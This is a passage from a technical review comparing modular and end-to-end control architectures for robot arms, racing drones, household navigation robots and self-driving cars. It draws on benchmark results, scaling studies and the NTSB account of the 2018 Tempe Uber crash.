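| 0.7 m | 3.6 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Reinforcement learning usually performed better than the robust method, but it needed more than 500,000 data points to reach its best performance, while the robust method needed fewer than 20,000. At 0.9 metres, changing the camera cut reinforcement learning's success rate from 99% to 1%, although the colour camera's typical error was only a few millimetres.

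Hiding the pole's top seems to have made a good controller harder to learn, as well as amplifying sensor errors. At 0.7 metres, both controllers failed even when they received exact distances, with no sensor error to amplify. These failures don't prove that the task was impossible. When the researchers fitted the robust controller's model to the full state instead of to distances alone, the controller recovered from a lean of 6.3 degrees at that height, even with the colour camera. The random starting leans in the main test were no larger than 2.9 degrees, though those runs also started with some motion.

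The experiment also does not favour modular or end-to-end design, since both controllers used the same separate perception networks. The limit applies to a controller that receives only one distance. A depth image also shows how far the visible part of the pole leans, but the interface discarded that information. An end-to-end controller might use the lean, and so might a modular controller whose perception network also reported it.

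### A wider interface or joint training?

An experiment with a robot arm comes closer to comparing the designs. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) tested whether training perception and control together would improve on training them separately. Most robots at the time still relied on hand-built vision. Their robot had to hang up a coat hanger, push a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle.

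The study compared three versions of a small network. The narrowest estimated the target's position as three points in space and passed those nine numbers to the control layers. A wider version dropped the position estimate and passed on the image locations of 32 visual features, or 64 numbers. In both, the vision layers had learned only to estimate position. The third version had the same structure as the wider one, but training on the task also adjusted its vision layers. The table gives success rates with the target in new positions.

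| Task | Position only | Visual features | Visual features, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 0% | 83% | 92% |
| Toy hammer | 18% | 75% | 87% |
| Bottle cap | Not reported | 58% | 83% |

Widening the interface raised the success rate by 29 to 83 percentage points, and joint training added another 8 to 25. So most of the gain over the narrow design came from letting more information through, which a modular design can also do.

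The narrow version failed because its position estimates were off by about a centimetre, and most of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres. Levine and colleagues found that joint training led the network to track more points on the target and on the robot's own arm. That may have helped it correct the position of one relative to the other without an exact estimate of either position.

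Joint training mattered more when the researchers added clutter or changed the setting. Across all four tasks, the jointly trained network succeeded in 79% of these 158 trials, compared with 47% for the same network with separately trained vision. With new positions and no clutter, the two networks succeeded in 90% and 78% of 132 trials, respectively. Even the jointly trained network tended to fail when the background changed drastically or other objects covered the target.

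The comparison between the two wider versions is unusually well controlled because they have the same structure, sensors and robot, but their training data differed. The separately trained vision layers learned from about 1,000 images of the target, while the jointly trained layers started from the same training and then also learned from images of the task. Some of the gain may come from those extra images. The joint network also began with training for a modular goal, estimating position.

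### Racing drones

Drone races measure performance by time, and small errors end in a crash. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe the drone system Swift in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Using only its own sensors, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Four of its ten defeats came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

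Swift kept perception separate from control but trained the controller to fly with its particular perception system. Conventional software tracked the drone's motion from camera images and inertial sensors, a network found the corners of the gates, and a Kalman filter combined the results. A second network, trained in simulation, turned the estimated state into commands. To measure the perception errors, Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone round the track while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. They modelled the errors with Gaussian processes, added them to the simulator and continued training the controller there. They also rewarded the controller for keeping the next gate in view, because that improves the position estimate.

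Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) tested a different boundary, between planning and control, in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*. One conventional design calculated the fastest trajectory in advance and tracked it. Another followed a planned path but adjusted its timing in flight. The third controller was trained by reinforcement learning, without a planned path. All three received the drone's position from motion capture or directly from the simulator.

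| Test | Tracks a trajectory | Follows a path | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator matching the design model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The trajectory tracker had the fastest laps when the drone behaved as the model predicted, but it often crashed even then. A trajectory that uses all the available thrust leaves none for corrections. Suppose that the drone should be doing 20 metres per second and falls a tenth of a second behind. It is now 2 metres from its planned position, and the tracker may cut a corner to catch up. The learned controller has no such timetable. Its reward at each step is roughly

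(previous distance to the next gate) − (present distance to the next gate)

so it simply continues towards the gate from wherever it is.

Song and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning won because it optimises better or because it had a better goal. A policy trained to track the planned trajectory was less accurate than the conventional controller, and both failed in the more realistic simulator. A policy trained to make progress towards the gates succeeded there. Both policies were trained with the same method, so the gain came from the goal.

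That is strong evidence that an interface can reduce performance, though part of the loss reflects a choice between speed and reliability. An earlier team tracked the same kind of trajectory with less thrust, and all of its real flights succeeded. Its lap time was 6.12 seconds, about 14% slower than the learned controller's 5.35 seconds, but the learned controller failed in 15% of its real flights. Because the position came from motion capture, the experiment provides no evidence about the boundary between perception and control.

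The leading race result of 2025 came from a drone that kept perception and control separate. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone, which won a competition in Abu Dhabi that April. The organisers allowed only a single forward camera and inertial sensors, with no external tracking. One network marks the pixels that belong to gates, an estimator combines them with a model of the drone's motion, and another network turns the estimated state into motor commands 500 times a second. The drone reached 100 kilometres an hour and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, although the published results give no finishing times for the final.

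Bahnam and colleagues trained several controllers for the event, and the faster ones were generally less reliable. The most reliable one succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4%). Their simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because it didn't accurately reproduce the errors in vision-based position estimates. Swift's designers had measured such errors with motion capture, which the Abu Dhabi rules prohibited. Another modular system, in *On Your Own* (2025), was competitive with a champion pilot in an arena that also lacked motion capture.

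Controllers that fly from pixels have come closer but have a shorter record. *Dream to Fly* (2025) trained one from images alone, without human demonstrations, and used it to fly a real drone at up to 9 metres per second. However, a computer rendered the images during the flight, in place of the drone's camera. Rendering avoids the blur, glare and noise of a real camera, which are a large part of what makes flying from pixels difficult.

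In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) used the drone's own camera and ran all the computing on board. The drone reached 21 metres per second and accelerations of 6 g, with a learned controller sending commands straight to the motors. A separate network still converts each camera image into a mask that shows only the gates, and the controller works from that mask. During training, the controller learns to reconstruct the drone's true position, speed and camera angle from its internal signals. Engineers can read these estimates in flight, which puts *SkyDreamer* close to the jointly trained designs for cars.

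Verraest and colleagues call champion-level performance "likely" and say SkyDreamer's speed and acceleration equal those of the best modular systems. A few months later, Bahnam and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SkyDreamer, wrote that vision-based end-to-end controllers had not yet matched the best results. The two statements are partly about different things, since a system can reach a high top speed without winning a race. Top speed also depends on the space available, and SkyDreamer reached 13 metres per second in an area 6 metres square.

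Learned control currently has a clear advantage in drone racing, but end-to-end perception does not. The best race results come from designs that estimate position explicitly but don't use a planned trajectory.

### Why recorded drives mislead

Most published comparisons of driving systems use recordings or simulators. In an *open-loop test*, the system proposes a path from recorded sensor data but never moves the car, and a program compares that path with the one the human driver took. UniAD's planning results came from such a test.

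Suppose a planner steers the car 0.2 metres too far to the right every second. When it is tested on a recording of a human driver, the next image shows the car back where the human drove it, so the error is 0.2 metres each time. On the road the errors add up, and unless the planner corrects them, the car is 2 metres off course after ten seconds. The recording also can't be used to measure how well a planner recovers from such a drift, because the recorded car always follows the human's path.

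An open-loop test can also penalise good driving. If the human overtook a parked van and the planner would have waited behind it, the two paths are far apart, but waiting may be just as safe. Guan and colleagues add that the recorded traffic can't react to the planner's choices. If the planner pulls out in front of a car, the recording doesn't show whether that car would have braked.

A closed-loop test, in which the system's commands move a simulated car, can measure recovery, collisions, progress along the route and traffic violations. But the results also depend on the simulator and the conventional controller that turns a planned path into steering. The main benchmarks balance these strengths and weaknesses differently.

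| Benchmark | What the planner receives | Do others react? | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes replays | Recorded sensor data | No | Recovery from its own mistakes |
| NAVSIM | Recorded sensor data | No | Reactions of other traffic, and recovery |
| nuPlan, closed-loop | Positions of objects and a map | Yes, in one of its modes | Performance with a camera |
| Bench2Drive | Images from the CARLA simulator | Yes | Performance with real images and traffic |
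| WOD-E2E | Recorded images of rare situations | No | Recovery, and ordinary driving |

NAVSIM evaluates the planned path for safety, progress and comfort instead of measuring only its distance from the human driver's path. WOD-E2E uses human ratings of alternative paths, so a planner can score well without copying the driver.

The planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge drove mainly by hand-written rules, which embarrassed supporters of learned planning. The contest showed that rules were still competitive when the planner received a list of objects and a map. It didn't test whether a modular car drives better than an end-to-end one, because no planner had to interpret images. A rule-based planner that does well with accurate object positions may do much worse when the positions are estimated from camera images taken in the rain.

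High scores on one benchmark don't guarantee high scores on another. Guan and colleagues report that safety-based scores from recordings predict closed-loop driving better than distance from the human's path does, but that recorded and closed-loop tests still rank some systems differently. One possible reason is that an overly cautious planner, which crawls or stops, may avoid collisions in short recorded scenes but take too long to finish a route in Bench2Drive. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results from at least one test with real recordings and one with reactive traffic.

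### What changed besides the design

Benchmark rankings can show which complete system scores best, but usually not which architecture is best, because the systems differ in too many other ways. Among systems tested in CARLA, TransFuser combines cameras with lidar, SimLingo uses a vision-language model, and LEAD's main innovation is a better-matched expert to imitate. If LEAD beats TransFuser, the gain might come from the training examples, the sensors or the network.

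The size of the planner also matters. ThinkTwice improved driving by strengthening the part of the network that produces the path, which Guan and colleagues take as evidence that this part can be a bottleneck. An end-to-end system might therefore beat a modular one because it has a larger planner, even if the modular system's interface does no harm. Guan and colleagues ask researchers to report the sensors, route information, controller, safety filters, training data, computing budget and random seeds with each score, because small differences in scores are otherwise hard to interpret.

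The comparisons in this table control these factors to different degrees.

| Comparison | What the researchers meant to change | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, separate or joint training | Whether the task trained the vision layers | The vision layers also learned from more images |
| Robot arm, position or features | The information passed to the controller | The number of inputs to the controller |
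| Drone, tracking or gate progress | The goal of training | Little; both versions had the true position |
| MonoRace and SkyDreamer | The boundary between perception and control | The training method, the calibration and the use of the accelerometer |
| Leading systems on a driving benchmark | Usually the whole system | Often sensors, data, size and computing power |

Some of the driving studies described earlier provide better-controlled comparisons than a table of leading scores. The study that replaced UniAD's planner kept the training objective the same, but it tested how a planner reads the scene, not whether perception should be separate. *UniTeD* is more directly relevant because it tested whether learning perception and planning together helps, and joint learning performed slightly better.

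*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) reviews the literature and proposes twelve yes-or-no questions to help engineers choose a design, but it adds no driving experiment. According to the abstract, the questions led to the design that the builders had chosen for seven of ten published systems. The list of contributions describes the same seven as "correct or partial" matches. This test shows how well the questions predict engineers' choices, but it can't show that those choices led to better driving, because the builders might have done better with another design. Kapse also names the lack of standard benchmarks as an obstacle to fair comparison.

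### Measuring the cost of the interface

A better experiment would separately vary how much information perception passes to the controller and whether the perception network is trained on the final task. Two settings for each would give four versions to compare.

| | Perception trained separately | Perception trained on the task as well |
|---|---|---|
| Position and error bounds only | Version A | Version B |
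| Full set of learned features | Version C | Version D |

All four versions would use the same sensors, images, number of weights, computing time and low-level controller. The perception networks in A and C would also be trained on images from the task, with position labels, so B and D would have no data advantage. Researchers would test every version in a closed loop. Comparing B with D would show how much the narrow interface lowers performance when everything is trained together, and comparing A with C would show the same when perception is trained alone. Comparing A with B, and C with D, would show the benefit of joint training. Researchers would need about 200 runs of each version to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence.

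Racing drones would suit this test, since the same model of drone has already flown with both a modular controller and SkyDreamer. The balancing pole would be cheaper, and researchers might learn more from it. At 0.7 metres, neither of the learned controllers kept the pole up when it received only the distance to the visible point. Researchers could give one new controller the whole depth image, and another the distance and the lean from a separate perception network. If only the first succeeded, the result would favour end-to-end design. If both did, the cause of the earlier failures would be the engineers' choice of what to pass on, and adding one number to the interface would fix it.

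## Which design copes with new conditions, and how prior knowledge helps

A company whose self-driving cars work well in Boston may want to run them in Singapore. It can collect data there and retrain one large network on all its data, or it can replace only the parts that no longer work, such as the sign detector. The first method is end-to-end and the second is modular, and supporters of each call theirs adaptable. Which adapts better depends on how much new data each needs and how much existing knowledge engineers can build in without data.

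### Counting failures part by part

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argued that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training each meaningful component separately. Both worked at Mobileye, whose own system uses separate modules.

Their argument starts with testing. A system that fails once in a billion situations and one that fails twice in a billion will probably both pass a test of a million situations. To show that the failure probability is at most ε, engineers need on the order of 1/ε examples, and training usually takes more.

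Now divide the system into parts. For the car to hit another vehicle, the detector must miss a vehicle and that vehicle must be in a dangerous position:

P(failure) = P(dangerous position) × P(miss, given a dangerous position)

The last factor is hard to measure because few vehicles in the recordings are in dangerous positions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that it is no larger than the miss rate for vehicles in general, which engineers can measure on every vehicle in every image. They reason that dangerous vehicles are close and easy to see.

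The same reasoning covers a failure that needs T things to go wrong together, such as a camera and a radar both missing a car. Let each have probability p, and let the earlier failures multiply the probability of the next one by at most c. Then

P(failure) ≤ (c·p)ᵀ

With p at one in a million, c = 1.1 and T = 3, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the three parts fails would support that bound with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system to the same standard would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ examples without a failure.

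The weak point is c, which was 100 in the earlier example of a camera and a lidar that both fail in fog. Engineers could not use 16 million examples to confirm that c is only 1.1, because two nearly independent parts that each fail once in a million examples fail together only about once in 10¹². They would have to assume the value of c.

The bound for the whole car has another gap:

P(failure) ≤ 2 × (sum of the parts' failure probabilities) + P(failure although every part works)

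Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a burst tyre as an example for the last term and assume such events are rare enough to ignore. But Elluswamy's complaint about interfaces concerns this term, because a car can crash even when every detector works if the interface omits something the planner needs. Bounding the probability of such failures again takes on the order of 1/ε examples, so dividing the system saves data only on the failures engineers have thought of.

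Later theory on a simpler kind of learner finds a smaller gap. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies learners that apply one function repeatedly, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. If the training data show every intermediate step, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of steps. If the data show only the final answer, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. End-to-end learning can even need less data than learning the steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a task whose steps are hard to learn but whose final answer is the same whatever the steps are, so a learner that only has to give the answer needs no examples. Similarly, a car that brakes the same way for every van doesn't have to learn to tell one make of van from another.

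### The price of being right everywhere

These results are probabilistic, and a worst-case guarantee takes more data. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* shows why with the example of an unstable machine whose perception is perfect throughout a tested region except at one point, where it reports zero. A test at random positions will almost certainly miss that point and find no error, but the machine can still pass through the point while following a route inside the region. The false reading then sends the machine to the edge of the region, where perception reports zero again and the machine goes out of control.

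To rule this out, engineers need samples close to every position. The number grows in proportion to

(r/γ)ᵖ

where r is the radius of the region, γ is how far from a sample its information is still useful, and p is the number of state variables that affect the image. If γ is a tenth of r, then two variables take about 100 samples and six take about a million, leaving out constant factors. Control also improves slowly with more data. To halve the bound on the performance lost to perception errors, engineers need 64 times as much data with two variables and 1,024 times as much with six.

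In the formula, the number of samples depends on other road users but not on the number of pixels. The positions of ten cars add 20 variables, which multiplies the number of samples by 10²⁰, so no fleet can collect enough data with either design.

Prior knowledge can remove variables. A camera's position and orientation have six, because it can move in three directions and turn about three axes. If the camera is fixed to a car on a flat road, the designers already know its height, pitch and roll, so only three variables remain. With ten values per variable, the number of combinations falls from a million to a thousand, provided the road is flat.

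### Finding a chair in a strange house

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known test of the two designs in new surroundings. In six homes it had no data about, a household robot had to find a chair, couch, plant, toilet, television or bed. It had to stop within a metre of the object in at most 200 steps, with no more than 20 collisions. The researchers ran 60 searches with each of three systems.

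The modular system recognised objects with a network trained on ordinary photographs and placed them on a top-down map with 5-centimetre cells. A second network, trained in simulation, used the map to choose where to search, and conventional software planned the path. The classical system was the same except that it always went to the nearest unexplored area. The end-to-end network converted camera images and the target object's name directly into movements. It had learned in simulation from 80,000 human demonstrations.

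| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, with learned search | 81% | 90% |
| Classical search | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 48% | 23% |

The study reports that the end-to-end approach fell from 77% success in simulation to 23% in real homes, but the two figures come from different versions. The version that scored 77% failed all ten searches in the first real home, so the researchers chose the version that did best there, which had scored 48% in simulation. The fall for that version, from 48% to 23%, is smaller than the one reported, but the gap between the two designs in real homes is still very large.

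Simulated rooms don't look like real ones. An object-recognition network trained on real images scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones, while one trained in simulation scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. The end-to-end network had to act on such images at every step, whereas the modular system's search network received only the map, where a couch looks the same whether the room is real or simulated.

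Another difference is that the modular system learned to see from real photographs, while the end-to-end network learned much of its vision in simulation. The experiment doesn't show that an end-to-end network trained in real homes would fail. But that training would take many supervised hours in people's houses, which a modular design avoids by training each part on whatever data are available. Gervet and colleagues could also swap the modular system's recognition network without retraining the rest, but they had to retrain the end-to-end network when the robot's camera had a narrower view than the simulated one.

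### What large pretrained models changed

Since then, researchers have built navigation systems on *vision-language models*, networks pretrained on vast numbers of images and texts. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared several of these systems in simulated homes. They first checked the benchmark by hand and removed 23% of the searches for new kinds of object, because the labels were wrong or missing. The table shows success rates on the searches they kept. "Familiar" goals are kinds of object that appeared as goals in the benchmark's training set.

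| System | Design | Familiar goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgRL | The benchmark's original learned baseline | 60.7% | 26.0% |
| VLFM | Modular, with no navigation training | 53.6% | 52.8% |
| LightNav-0 | End-to-end, pretrained | 67.4% | 60.8% |
| StopWatch | Separate perception and policy, both pretrained | 77.6% | 69.6% |

VLFM's scores barely differ because all the goals were new to it. LightNav-0 beat it here and on a second collection of homes, but not on a third. So a pretrained end-to-end network can now handle new kinds of objects better than a ready-made modular system.

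StopWatch did better still. An end-to-end network that Liu and colleagues trained came within 25 centimetres of the goal in 76% of searches but succeeded in only 52%, because it often failed to stop, as Gervet and colleagues' network had. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct list of objects in view and the correct distance to the goal, success rose to 89%. StopWatch therefore uses one network to estimate the objects and distance as text, and another to choose movements from the images and that text. Each demonstration contains only one example of stopping, at its end, whereas the perception network can learn from object and distance labels in every frame. A single network that did both jobs navigated worse than the two separate networks.

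That last result may not be general. In *GG-Nav*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 373 failed searches by another pretrained system and found that the target had appeared in the camera images in 68% of them. They trained one network to draw a box round each candidate object before it chose a movement, and stopping errors fell by 49.4%. Both studies support explicitly estimating where the goal is, but their results differ on whether a second network is needed.

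All these success rates come from simulation. Zhu and colleagues also ran their system on a four-legged robot in real surroundings, but only as a demonstration. High simulation scores did not carry over to real homes in 2022, so these results can't overturn Gervet and colleagues' finding.

### More hours or more cities

Driving companies can train on real images, which removes the robot's main handicap. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small end-to-end network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They tested it on recordings from regions that were not in the training set. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error three seconds ahead from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. With the error after 16 hours set to about 1, their results followed the curve

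error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

The curve gives 0.581 at 8,192 hours and 0.543 with unlimited data, only about 7% lower. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours, or 31 years of non-stop driving. Tesla's fleet could record that much driving in about an hour and a half, if Elluswamy's figure of 500 years a day is right.

The floor of 0.543 is specific to this network. A network with 31.5 million weights instead of 18.4 million needed only about 3,000 hours of data to reach the same error. The closed-loop results are more worrying. On two simulated motorway routes, the distance driven before the car left the road stopped improving at about a kilometre after 256 hours of data, and enlarging part of the network did not help. The researchers attribute this partly to compounding errors in imitation learning.

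*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports the opposite, that closed-loop failures fell steadily as training compute grew. Its models forecast the movements of road users, which is closer to the planning half of a pipeline than to steering from pixels. The two results are compatible if the first network was limited by its ability to read images in the simulator.

The content of the extra hours also matters. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), an earlier scaling study found that adding rare situations helped more than adding random ones. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, reports that 63,000 scenarios from two datasets prepared a model for new scenes better than 200,000 from one of them. However, the study measured how much the scenes surprised the model, which is little indication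 of how well a car would drive.

A driving network can perform worse when it moves to a new city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive, a driving network, only on recordings from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The paper then tried *test-time adaptation*, in which the network keeps adjusting itself while it runs.

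| Test area | Path error, unchanged / adapted | Collision rate, unchanged / adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m / 1.25 m | 0.51% / 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m / 0.90 m | 0.45% / 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m / 0.98 m | 0.10% / 0.06% |

Adaptation recovered between a tenth and about a third of the lost accuracy. These are open-loop tests, and Singapore differs from Boston in many ways, including which side of the road people drive on.

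Retraining a driving policy for a new city does not always require demonstrations from local drivers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted Singapore driving policies to Boston and Pittsburgh using one reward function and no demonstrations from either city. The adapted policies did much better than the unadapted ones.

Replacing a modular car's perception module would not be enough to adapt it to a new city. *CityGen* (2026) lists three things that change between cities: appearance, road layout and the behaviour of traffic. A new perception module deals only with the first. The team may also have to retrain the forecasting module and revise the planner, though it can test each of these changes separately.

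### Where engineers can put what they know

Both designs can use prior knowledge instead of learning everything from data. Modular systems usually express it as equations and rules, while end-to-end systems mostly build it into the inputs, the training or the network structure.

| Knowledge | In a modular pipeline | In a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Camera geometry | Formulas that turn pixels into positions | A built-in grid seen from above |
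| Vehicle physics | Equations of motion in the controller | Vehicle data as an extra input; a simulator for training |
| Maps | Lanes and speed limits for the planner | An extra input; a source of training images |
| Traffic rules | Limits on the permitted plans | Rewards, penalties and chosen examples |

A conventional controller stores a vehicle's wheelbase and mass as numbers, which an engineer can change when moving it to a van, whereas a network trained on one car has that car's behaviour built into its weights. *MVAdapt* (2026) gives a learned driving model the physical properties of its vehicle as an input. In the CARLA simulator, the model then completed more than 97% of the route on average in vehicles it had never driven. It did worse in a truck with extreme physical properties, for which it needed a few extra examples.

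Another way is to train the network on more than the driving command. UniAD does this with *auxiliary losses* based on lane and object labels. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses two other losses. One trains the network to predict a pretrained image model's output for upcoming scenes, which brings in knowledge from outside driving. The other penalises internal signals that reveal which training town the car is in, so that the network relies on features the towns share. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) studies whether additional driving data becomes more useful when the network predicts the future scene, which gives it far more to learn from than the path alone.

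Designers can build prior knowledge into a *mid-level representation*, which is computed from the pixels and used to make the decision. An example is an image in which each pixel carries a label such as "road" or "car" instead of a colour. Gervet and colleagues recommend such inputs for robots because they look much the same in simulation and reality. *SkyDreamer* uses a mask of the racing gates in this way. Like any interface, though, a label image leaves out whatever its designers didn't list.

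A *differentiable planner* keeps hand-written equations inside a system that still learns as a whole. Suppose the planner chooses the speed u that minimises

(u − 15)² + w·(u − 5)²

where 15 metres per second is the normal speed, 5 is a cautious speed, and w is a network's estimate of the danger. The answer is u = (15 + 5w)/(1 + w), which is 10 for w = 1 and 7 for w = 4. Its derivative, −10/(1 + w)², tells the training procedure how much the speed falls when w rises. If human drivers slow to 7 in such a scene and the planner chose 10, training raises w. Engineers can also add a speed limit that the planner must obey for every value of w. The design of Trisovic and colleagues, in which a network adjusts a controller's objective, uses a related idea.

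Maps can help even a network that doesn't use them while driving. *CityGen* uses a new city's detailed map to generate training images in that city's style, without human labels. This puts knowledge that a pipeline would use while driving into the training data instead.

### Stopping for a school bus

In most of the United States, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, though drivers on the far side of a divided road are usually exempt. Robotaxis have broken this rule on public roads.

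In a modular pipeline, an engineer can write the rule down directly:

stop if (school bus) and (red lights flashing or arm out) and not (far side of a divided road)

The perception module must supply each of these facts. If its object list contains only "bus", engineers have to add "school bus" and the states of the lights and the arm, then collect labelled images and retrain the detector. The lights blink, so the module also has to combine several frames. The map or the camera must show whether a barrier divides the road. Once this works, engineers can test the rule on every combination of inputs and switch it off in a country that has no such law. But if perception recognises the lights in only 99 of 100 encounters, the car will pass one bus in a hundred, even if the rule is correct.

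Engineers can't write the rule into an end-to-end network as code, so they have to train the network to follow it. If a human driver meets a stopped school bus once in 100 hours, 8,192 hours of driving contain about 82 encounters. If one in ten is on a divided road, only about eight can teach the exemption, and some of those drivers will have stopped anyway. The network will also copy drivers who broke the law unless engineers remove those examples. Engineers can search the fleet's recordings for more buses, add an output that reports the stop arm, or penalise the network in simulation for driving past. A pretrained vision-language model may already associate the stop arm with stopping, but engineers still have to show that this association affects the vehicle's path.

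The learned approach has an advantage in situations the written rule doesn't cover. For example, a police officer may wave traffic past a broken-down bus, or children may be crossing before the bus driver has put out the stop arm. A network that has learned from enough human drivers may respond sensibly in both cases.

A jointly trained system could learn to drive around school buses and still check its plans against the written rule. That check needs the same information from perception as the modular version does, so engineers would still have to do the work on the detector, but they could change one line when the law changes.

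### When the knowledge is wrong

Prior knowledge reduces the data a system needs only if that knowledge is correct. In the household experiment, five of the modular robot's six failures came from its depth camera. The mapping software treats each depth reading as a solid surface in a straight line from the camera, an assumption that fails for mirrors. In one case, a mirror caused the software to map a second bed where there should have been a wall. The end-to-end network also did worse in the real world when Gervet and colleagues trained it with a ready-made model of depth-camera noise, probably because the model did not match their camera's noise.

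An outdated map can be worse than none. Suppose roadworks have moved a lane one metre to the right. The map still puts the lane centre at 0, with a standard error of 0.1 metres, and the camera correctly puts it at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.3. The usual way to combine two measurements weights each by one over its squared error:

(100 × 0 + 11.1 × 1.0) / (100 + 11.1) = 0.10 metres

The car steers toward a point 0.9 metres from the true centre and, with only 0.8 metres of room on each side, crosses the line. The formula also gives the combined estimate a standard error of 0.095 metres, smaller than that of either measurement alone, so a controller that relies on this figure treats the estimate as more accurate than it is.

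A pipeline makes the conflict easy to detect. If both measurements are sound, they should rarely differ by more than about 0.6 metres (twice the standard error of their difference), so a gap of one metre is a reason to distrust the map and slow down. Someone has to write that test and decide which source to believe.

A network that receives the map as an input can make the same mistake, and the mistake is harder to see. If the maps in its training data were nearly always right, training will have done little to teach it when to ignore them. Engineers can train it on maps they have deliberately altered, by shifting lanes and removing junctions, while leaving the human driver's path correct, so that the network has to use the camera to reduce its loss. This works only for the kinds of error the engineers think of, and the written test has the same weakness.

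### Moving both designs to a new city

The dispute is about the resources each design needs to adapt, so an experiment should measure them. Two teams would start with cars that drive equally well in one city, with the same sensors and training data. Each team would then get the same allowance of recorded hours, labels, computing time and engineers' working days to adapt its car to a second city. The modular team could replace any part, and the end-to-end team could retrain everything. At several points during the adaptation, independent testers would measure failures per kilometre in a closed loop.

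The testers should change one thing at a time before they change everything together. They could alter only the weather and the look of the buildings, then only the road layout, then a single traffic rule. The modular team should win easily on the rule change. If it also won on layout and appearance, it would be hard to dispute that its design is more adaptable. If the end-to-end team caught up after a few hundred hours of local data, the modular advantage would matter mainly to companies without a fleet to collect that data.

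Both cars would also have to go back to the first city. Retraining a whole network can change its behaviour where nobody wanted a change, so engineers would have to repeat their safety tests there. A new sign detector can also cause problems, but only through the signs it reports.

For household robots, the corresponding test is much easier to run. Someone could take LightNav-0, StopWatch, GG-Nav and the 2022 modular system into six unfamiliar homes and repeat the 60 searches with each. The original study took 45 hours of robot time for three systems, so four would take about 60 hours.

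## What road use, crashes and recalls show

Cars that rely on learned perception have now driven billions of miles on public roads. Crash rates show how often a whole fleet fails, but not why. Investigators can sometimes identify which part of the feedback loop failed in a particular crash. People who argue about modular and end-to-end software often use one kind of evidence where they need the other.

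### Tempe, 2018: detected, then forgotten

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and modular software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The following account comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

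Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The table shows how the software then classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
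| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software dropped the earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. The planner therefore received a series of new objects that stood still or moved alongside the car, when one person was walking across the road. The first change of class, when lidar took over from radar, also discarded the radar's speed estimate.

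Her earlier positions would have revealed the danger. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved about 4 metres sideways between 5.6 and 2.6 seconds before impact, more than a lane's width. At 2.6 seconds, the car was still nearly 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and increases in braking to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

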